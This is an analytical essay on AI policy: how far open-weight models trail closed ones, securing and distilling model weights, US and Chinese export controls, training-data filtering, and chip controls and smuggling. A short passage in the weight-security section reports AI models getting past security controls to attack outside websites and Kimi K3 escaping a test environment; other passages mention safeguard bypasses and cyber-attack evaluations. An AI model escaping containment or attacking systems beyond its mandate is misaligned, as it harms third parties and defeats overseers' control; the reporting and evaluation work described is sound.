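The *lag* of open-weight models is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that is about as capable. CAISI (2026) has reported on GLM-5.2 and, in May, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October estimate for Epoch AI, covers only skill at hacking. The machine learning engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps a running comparison, which HeadTopics' Japanese page *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises as of 3 December.

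| Estimate (2026) | Open models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | The best available, January to May | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Leading open models | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
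| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |

The estimates disagree partly because the methods use different standards for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model, then recalculates the scores many times on random samples of the data. It counts an open model as caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would be six months rather than four.

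The choice of tests matters even more. Developers publish scores on well-known tests and may have tuned their models to do well on them. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models from two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some unpublished ones, rated V4 Pro level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro nearly matched the best closed model in mathematics, scoring 97 percent against 100 percent on one set of problems. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against 78 percent.

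To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is one half. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results and compares models by their ability scores. This lets it rank models that took somewhat different tests, but the ranking still depends on which tests it included.

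By mid-2026 the lag in cyber ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for models released during most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that test single skills and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks, which require a long series of steps without human help. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also warned that its figures came from comparisons with models from before April 2026, when two closed models made unusually large gains.

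Later results suggest that open models did not immediately match those gains. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the frontier. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Barry's October figure of a six-to-seven-month lag fits this result, but his method differs from AISI's, so the two numbers alone do not show that the lag grew.

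Raschka's 64 days is the shortest estimate that HeadTopics lists for any model in his comparison, and it depends on the day he measures from. He counts back from an open model's release to that of the first closed model to score as high on a fixed index. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and the closed model it had matched was 93 days old. Epoch AI's average includes such waiting time. Results can also differ between versions of the same company's index. On one cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and K3.1 Pro scored 47. That article suggests that tighter access to chips and stronger defences against distillation could widen the lag of Chinese models to nine months, but this is a projection.

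Most of these figures probably understate the lag. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that companies do not always release their best closed models. The figures also apply only to users with enough chips to run the models. In Mozilla's data, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on a general index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below it. Both gaps are larger than the one between the best open and closed models. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an August 2025 study found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

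The difference between a four-month lag and an eight-month lag matters to a company that has to repair its software before attackers get better tools. But even the longest of these measured lags is under a year, while enriched uranium has stayed scarce for eighty years. The lag also depends on a few developers, most of them currently Chinese. If they stopped releasing their best models, the lag would grow quickly, although everyone who had downloaded the existing models would still have them.

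### Skill without volume

Each running copy of a model takes up chips. After training, the developer in the worked example could divide its 29,000 chips into about 2,200 groups of 13 and run a copy of the model on each. Someone who had downloaded the same weights and owned 13 chips could run one copy. That copy would be as capable as any of the developer's, but the developer could produce about 2,200 times as much output.

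For some tasks a small volume is enough. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at a simulated attack at roughly $85 with either of two closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At these prices, people can make up for some lack of skill by trying again. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate, but if the true rate is one in ten, another ten attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

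Volume matters most for automated AI research, in which models do the work of the scientists and engineers who improve AI. A developer could run thousands of copies at once, each working on a different idea, and use other chips to test the ideas by training experimental models. Someone with the same weights and only 13 chips could run a few capable copies but would have almost no chips for experiments. If AI research speeds up in this way, a large part of the leading developers' advantage will come from their chips, and they will keep that part even if their weights leak.

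This protection does not apply to a government or large company that has its own data centres and obtains the weights, since it would gain both skill and volume. Others can rent as many chips as they can afford and cloud companies will allow. A few copies of a strong model might also find ways to get more out of the same chips. This would probably be slow for a small group because of the compute needed for experiments, but that reasoning is based on how AI research works today. A model that could accurately predict the results of experiments would need to run fewer of them.

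Serving all of a model's users generally takes many times more compute than training it did, but one user can do a great deal with very little. Sastry and colleagues therefore expect controls on compute to work poorly against small deployments, especially once the weights are public. They think tracking chips could still help authorities find out who can run models at the largest scale.

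## Keeping model weights from spreading

Companies that keep their models closed use security measures against theft and imitation, and since 2025 the American and Chinese governments have tried to use export law to control where weights go. All of these measures have to work before the weights get out.

### Leaks and theft

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It sent the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down tools for downloading them, but people were already sharing the files directly between their computers. Within another week a programmer got a LLaMA model running on a laptop. In July Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

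Each approved researcher had received a complete copy of the weights, so a single careless recipient could leak them. The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when a compressed copy of one of its unreleased models appeared online. Its chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Both companies had given their weights to outsiders, so keeping hackers out of their own systems would not have prevented the leaks.

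RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and tampering with equipment before delivery. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand.

| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Effort behind such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
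| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

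The levels are expert judgements, and a company may not learn that it has overrated its security until someone steals its weights. The last column still shows why the higher levels matter. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a state that stole one for $10 million would spend far less than if it trained its own. Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Much of their near-term advice is to reduce exposure, for instance by keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems and letting fewer people read them.

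The size of a weights file makes it easier to protect. An answer of 1,000 words takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a group of servers that sends out a million such answers a day transmits about 6 gigabytes. At that rate, sending out a one-terabyte weights file would take more than five months. A developer can therefore cap outgoing traffic at a level that customers never notice but that makes theft over the network very slow. The cap doesn't stop an employee who can copy the file to a drive and carry it out.

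Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had started limiting outgoing traffic in this way and required two people to approve access to weights. It aimed its protections mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not try to cover the most sophisticated insiders or states that singled the company out. These protections roughly match RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. It adds that one developer's security benefits society much less if others don't match it, since a thief can target the developer with the weakest security.

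Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. Publishing this doesn't test the protections, and outsiders still can't confidently place any company on RAND's scale. No leading developer is publicly known to claim that it could stop a major state that made stealing its weights a priority.

AI models have also become a security problem themselves. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported incidents in which their models got past security controls and attacked other organisations' websites, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI. None of these reports concerned the theft of weights, but a model running on its developer's servers is already behind many of the defences that protect its weights.

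### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation doesn't require stealing a model's weights. In its original form, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each possible answer. A competitor who pays to use the teacher usually sees only its text, but that can be enough. The competitor sends the teacher many questions, discards the answers that fail a check (a program that doesn't run, for example), and fine-tunes its own model on the rest, which spares it the expense of finding good answers itself.

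In March 2023 a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500, and got a chatbot that followed instructions fairly well. But *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) then found that models trained this way picked up the original model's confident style much better than its factual accuracy, and that they easily fooled human raters.

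Later attempts at imitation looked much more successful. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open Alibaba model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with step-by-step solutions from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the result beat an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model on competition mathematics. Alibaba's model had already learned a great deal of mathematics, which probably explains most of the improvement over earlier work. A few examples can teach a strong model to reason at greater length, but they can't give a weak model the knowledge it lacks. If so, distillation mostly helps companies that already have a good model and chips to train it on.

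In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is far less text than is needed to train a large model from scratch, but about 16,000 times as many examples as *s1* used.

In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, American officials said they would investigate Chinese companies over distillation and might impose sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that developers in both countries commonly distil models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In its English text, the ministry accused Washington of "stigmatizing Chinese companies" on fabricated grounds. On 8 September three American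 security agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory alleging "industrial-scale" distillation. The ministry responded the next day, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

Developers routinely distill their own models, and others' with permission, so both parts of the ministry's reply could be true. The dispute is about secretly distilling a competitor's models when the competitor forbids it. Outsiders can't settle whether this happened, because the best evidence is in the accusers' account records. Even if the accusations are correct, it is still unclear how much of Kimi K3's ability came from American models and how much from Moonshot's own training.

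A developer can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are, limiting how many queries each can make, hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. But if it sells answers, it can't withhold them from an imitator whose several thousand accounts look like those of ordinary customers.

### The control on weights, 2025 to 2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. The rule added weights to the American control list under the classification number ECCN 4E091.

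The control covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, counting any later fine-tuning. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS did not believe any existing model had reached this level but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon. A developer would need a licence to send the weights of such a model to any other country. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, lists 18 favoured destinations, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, for which officials would normally approve applications. They would normally refuse applications for other destinations.

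Published weights were exempt, however large the model. Closed models also needed no licence if they were trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. Companies could also build closed models on a published one without a licence, as long as their additional training used no more than 10 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a published model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that limit was 3 × 10^25. For published models trained with less than 10^26, the limit was a flat 10^25.

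The government thus granted weights the published exclusion that it had denied to encryption software in the 1990s. The reasoning is sensible as far as it goes, because a licence can't keep a file from people who can already download it. But a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India could post them for the whole world without one. The exclusion left publication, which nobody can reverse, entirely to the developer's judgement. A rule that required a licence to publish would have faced the free-speech objections that the *Bernstein* majority accepted, although a court might see a trillion numbers that no human reads as closer to object code than to source code.

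The control also covered weights trained in foreign data centres that used advanced chips under American export control. It did so through a foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to some foreign goods because of the American technology used to make them. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company that would have needed an American licence to transfer its own model to another company in China.

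This was an ingenious way to get authority over a file through the hardware used to make it, but it would have been hard to enforce. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that transfers of software and data are much harder for officials to see than shipments, and that proving a violation requires special audits and digital forensics. American officials could hardly have carried out such audits at two companies in Shenzhen.

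No company had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements took effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. It did not then formally repeal the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. That summer, an article in the National Law Review noted that 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule were still in the printed regulations, and that officials could start enforcing them again without notice.

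The US export control on model weights formally ended with a new rule on chips, which BIS issued on 15 November 2026 and which took effect four days later. BIS (2026) announced it as a measure on remote access to advanced chips and servers and did not mention weights. But according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule removed both 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. The United States therefore no longer has a general export control written for model weights.

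The United States still has some indirect controls on model weights. Under a January 2026 rule on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, for example, cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer weights trained on them. Older rules on sensitive technology are poorly suited to weights. As SIPRI explains, they usually cover information only if it is "required" to make or use a listed item, and a general-purpose model isn't specially required for any of them. Governments can also restrict unlisted technology that is going to a weapons programme or a military user, and the Commerce Department used such a power in June 2026.

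### The letters to Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on releasing advanced models. Soon afterwards Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq cites reports that another American company then warned senior officials about the models. Researchers had apparently found a way to bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking skills, which included finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

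On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign citizens on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Anthropic said that it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

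A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners" and the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days, with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. The Commerce Department never published either letter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to the National Law Review.

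The department claimed that letting a foreigner use Anthropic's model over the internet is itself an export, even though Anthropic had not sent its weights to anyone. Mayer Brown calls this claim novel, because BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. The department also relied on a provision about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it required a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

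The department's view has some merit. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that American export law covers technical information about weapons however it was produced, so a developer may be exporting such information when its model writes it for a foreign user. The exclusion for published information may not apply, because an answer written for one person has not been published. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers with plain questions and no tricks. Every model produced information in at least one category that an expert thought the law probably restricts, although nobody built anything to check whether the information was right. This argument supports controls on particular answers more than a licence requirement for every use of a model, since most uses have nothing to do with weapons or hacking.

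The first letter was very effective at taking a capability away from people because Anthropic held the only copies of the weights and officials had to write to only one company. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have cut off access to them.

The shutdown also had large drawbacks. For two weeks it took both models away from organisations that the government later approved to use one of them for defence. At a summit that month the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". The National Law Review makes the same point about Chinese open-weight models, which customers can run without depending on an American company. By mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that directs requests to different models. A government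 that uses its control over closed models too freely may therefore push foreign users towards models it can't control.

### China's Announcement 48

China reached a different view of what counts as an export. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted for export. Of these, 23 concern AI. The draft would ban the export of six of them and require licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

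The main proposal on AI models would require a licence to export a large model's core technology, which includes weights, saved copies from partway through training, source code and design. A model falls under the proposal if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it is at a "globally leading" level, which means in the world's top ten on public evaluations.

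ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology, examined each threshold. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first, since the largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. Four had reached the second, including Kimi K3. Chinese developers have fewer chips than American developers and favour designs like Kimi K3.1 Pro's, which use only a few of their weights at a time, so the number of weights is the better measure of a leading Chinese model. A developer could avoid the second threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The third is much harder to avoid, because its rankings cover specialised skills, safety, training efficiency and how often people use a model, and the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

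The proposal exempts technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. Customers abroad may also keep using restricted models through an app, a website or an API, which lets other software use a model. In answers reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry explained that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, but the licence would be automatic if, for example, the Chinese company owned the cloud service. Publishing a model's weights would also qualify for an automatic licence, granted more or less when the paperwork is filed.

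| | Publishing weights | Sending closed weights abroad | Foreigners using the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4E091 (2025, never enforced) | Exempt | Licence | Not covered |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence, presumably | Licence | Licence |
| Announcement 48 (draft) | Automatic licence | Licence | Not covered |

The automatic licence may be the most important entry. Under 4E091 a developer could publish without telling anyone, whereas the Chinese draft would require it to file first. Officials would then know about a release before it happened and could later stop making approval automatic. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it remained unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice.

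One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately, requiring anyone who exports a listed technology to register beforehand until the revised catalogue comes into force. The rule applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into foreign ownership, and the ministry can add other cases. etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that the registration form covers details such as the recipient, destination and expected value. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release, according to ChinaTalk.

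According to a social media account linked to state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well over the second threshold, on 4 November. So far the system has recorded open releases without visibly preventing any. ChinaTalk also thought developers had a reason to hurry, because weights published before the final rule would already be public and therefore exempt.

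Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that Alibaba, by contrast, had released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. They connect this decision, and other companies' moves to reduce their models' hacking ability, to the government's proposal, but a company can also have commercial reasons for keeping its best model closed.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the list of controlled technologies and the activities that need registration as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still treated the catalogue changes as a proposal.

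### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

People who have a model's weights can usually undo its safeguards, so some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge by removing it from the training data. Someone who downloads the weights then has to teach the model that knowledge, which should be harder than getting it to stop refusing.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on nearly the same data. For some of them, they first used a list of terms to flag documents that might help someone make biological weapons, then removed either all the flagged documents or only those that a second, more careful filter classified as dangerous. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.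 The filtered models did little better than guessing on tests of the dangerous knowledge, and about as well as the unfiltered model on other tests.

The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times as much as models whose developers add safeguards after training. The computing cost of such an attack is trivial. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so:

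6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations

One H100 would finish that in about nine hours at the speed assumed earlier. The attacker's main difficulty is finding the text, which amounts to more than 2,000 long books on a narrow subject.

O'Brien and colleagues report a serious gap in the method. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance by connecting it to a search engine, because filtering leaves its ability to read and reason intact. The tests were also mostly multiple-choice questions, which are very different from laboratory work, and the models were more than a hundred times smaller than the leading open ones. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that remains. Filtering also doesn't stop another developer from publishing an unfiltered model of the same ability.

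Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to measure how much risk remained. It had filtered some material on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from their training data. Its researchers then trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. This test is useful because a developer can run it while it can still cancel the release, but it covers only the methods that its own researchers thought of.

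Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology. Removing cybersecurity data lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's hacking test by only about a tenth, although Xiaojian Li, founder of the security company Fangcun AI, calls removing offensive material from training a good balance between cost and effectiveness in Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Much of hacking is ordinary programming skill applied to finding other people's mistakes, and a developer can't filter that out without making the model worse for the programmers who pay for it. Defenders need the same skill to find the mistakes first. Reflecting this difficulty, the Chinese draft would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical systems, but only require a licence for AI that helps people find software flaws.

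## The case for controlling chips and data centres

Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so a government that wants lasting influence over advanced AI has to act on the hardware. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for doing so. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers need very large amounts of compute to train the most capable models.
2. The chips that supply it are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few firms can make them.
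3. These properties let governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules against reckless development.
4. The compute needed for dangerous abilities will stay high.

They conclude that governing compute can play an important role in governing AI, but say it won't catch small specialised models, some of which could be dangerous. The fourth premise is the least secure, and they list improving algorithms and hardware among the threats to their approach. The first three premises are easier to check because the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022.

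### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Making an AI chip involves printing circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Each machine costs roughly $200 million, and the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one to China. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and it took about 70 percent of the revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Nvidia designs the leading chips but owns no factories. Most estimates put its share of AI chip sales in 2025 at 80 to 90 percent. Its share of computing power is lower, because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres.

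Many more companies handle the chips after Nvidia sells them. Server makers build them into machines, distributors resell the machines, and data centres in dozens of countries run them. A few officials can monitor ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, but no government has enough staff to monitor every reseller.

Compute is detectable because large training runs need large sites. The 29,000 chips in the worked example above draw about 20 megawatts, and the biggest sites use many times more, with substations and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But many ordinary data centres also use 20 megawatts, so finding a building doesn't reveal what its owner uses it for. Governments can ask companies for more information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American companies to report the largest computing clusters and training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump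 revoked it in January 2025. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to ship them, and a cloud company can refuse to rent them out. They are quantifiable in two senses. They come in whole units with serial numbers, so an inspector who counts them doesn't face the measurement errors that trouble a plutonium plant. Their speed is also known. American rules express it as total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 manages about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so:

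TPP = 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

What chips lack is an inspectorate like the IAEA. Nobody keeps an international register of them, though Sastry and colleagues propose one.

### Four years of American chip controls

BIS has revised its chip rules repeatedly.

| Date | Main change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips above a set speed that also exchange data quickly | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which were fast but exchanged data more slowly |
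| October 2023 | Data exchange no longer matters; licences for about 40 countries and for Chinese companies anywhere | Nvidia sold China the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's speed |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | China's chipmakers had more trouble getting memory |
| January 2025 | Worldwide AI Diffusion Rule; chip factories must check their customers | BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule |
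| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Washington relented in July, and Beijing then discouraged purchases |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Small deliveries from August |
| November 2026 | Licences to supply data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies | Beijing threatened countermeasures |

Each of the first two rules set a technical threshold, and Nvidia designed a chip that fell just below it. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made it famous at the turn of 2025, on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia had designed for the first rule. Its engineers wrote unusually detailed code to work around the slow links between the chips. BIS extended the controls to the H800 after a year, but Chinese companies kept those they had already bought.

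The controls on equipment are instead meant to impair China's ability to make advanced chips itself, the purpose BIS gave for its December 2024 package in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The factory checks of January 2025 came after analysts found silicon that TSMC had made for another company inside AI processors sold by Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Outside estimates put the number of pieces that reached Huawei at two to three million.

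### The H200 and two governments

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory and the same TPP. BIS had presumed it would refuse such sales, but in January it began judging them case by case. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States.

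Officials in Beijing then held up most of the trade. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that in July more Chinese companies had licensed access but deliveries were still negligible. The first batches reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, while several of the big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October, and announced without explanation on 17 November that it had stopped shipping.

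Under the assumptions used earlier, the chips waiting in Hong Kong could have trained about twenty models of 10^26 operations at once, each in 100 days. Washington had been willing to let much more compute into China than Chinese developers got. Since Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, the small number of H200s in China in 2026 is poor evidence that American controls work.

### Smuggling

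The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range mostly reflects how little is known. If the middle estimate is right and the chips were as fast as H100s, they would have been enough for almost five training runs of 10^26 operations. No Chinese developer is known to have done even one, so either the estimate is too high or the chips were spread among many owners and uses.

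Prosecutions show how smugglers evade export controls on chips. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they had diverted servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia and set up dummy servers to fool auditors. Counting chips therefore requires inspectors to visit warehouses and check what is inside the boxes.

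Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a much larger buyer, spending billions of dollars on Nvidia chips. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Affair Scandal as Shares Plunge*, its assets grew about ninetyfold in a year, to almost $3 billion. News reports allege that many of its chips went to Chinese companies, which Megaspeed denies. Singapore and the US Justice Department are investigating. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal* reports that the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of hindering efforts to put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

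The affair became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026, when The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was passing information to Beijing. China denies this, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* reports that Huang resigned on 12 November, after reports of a second relationship, with an Nvidia employee.

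None of the inquiries has publicly established where the chips are. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a complete census of them. A census should settle most of the question, yet nobody had published one in the year or so after the allegations appeared.

### Chinese chips

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI chips without extreme ultraviolet machines. It uses an older kind of light and exposes the silicon several times to draw fine patterns, which is slower and spoils more chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Some analysts thought Huawei could make several times as many, partly from its stockpile of TSMC silicon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei's 2025 output would have about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, and that this share would fall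 over the next two years because Nvidia was improving faster.

James's report describes Chinese-made chips as having cornered the Chinese market by August 2026. This is compatible with McGuire's estimate, because Chinese chips can have most of a market that is closed to foreign ones even if that market has too little compute. Whether the shortage lasts depends largely on lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which produced the required light but had not yet made a working chip.

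### Chinese and American training runs

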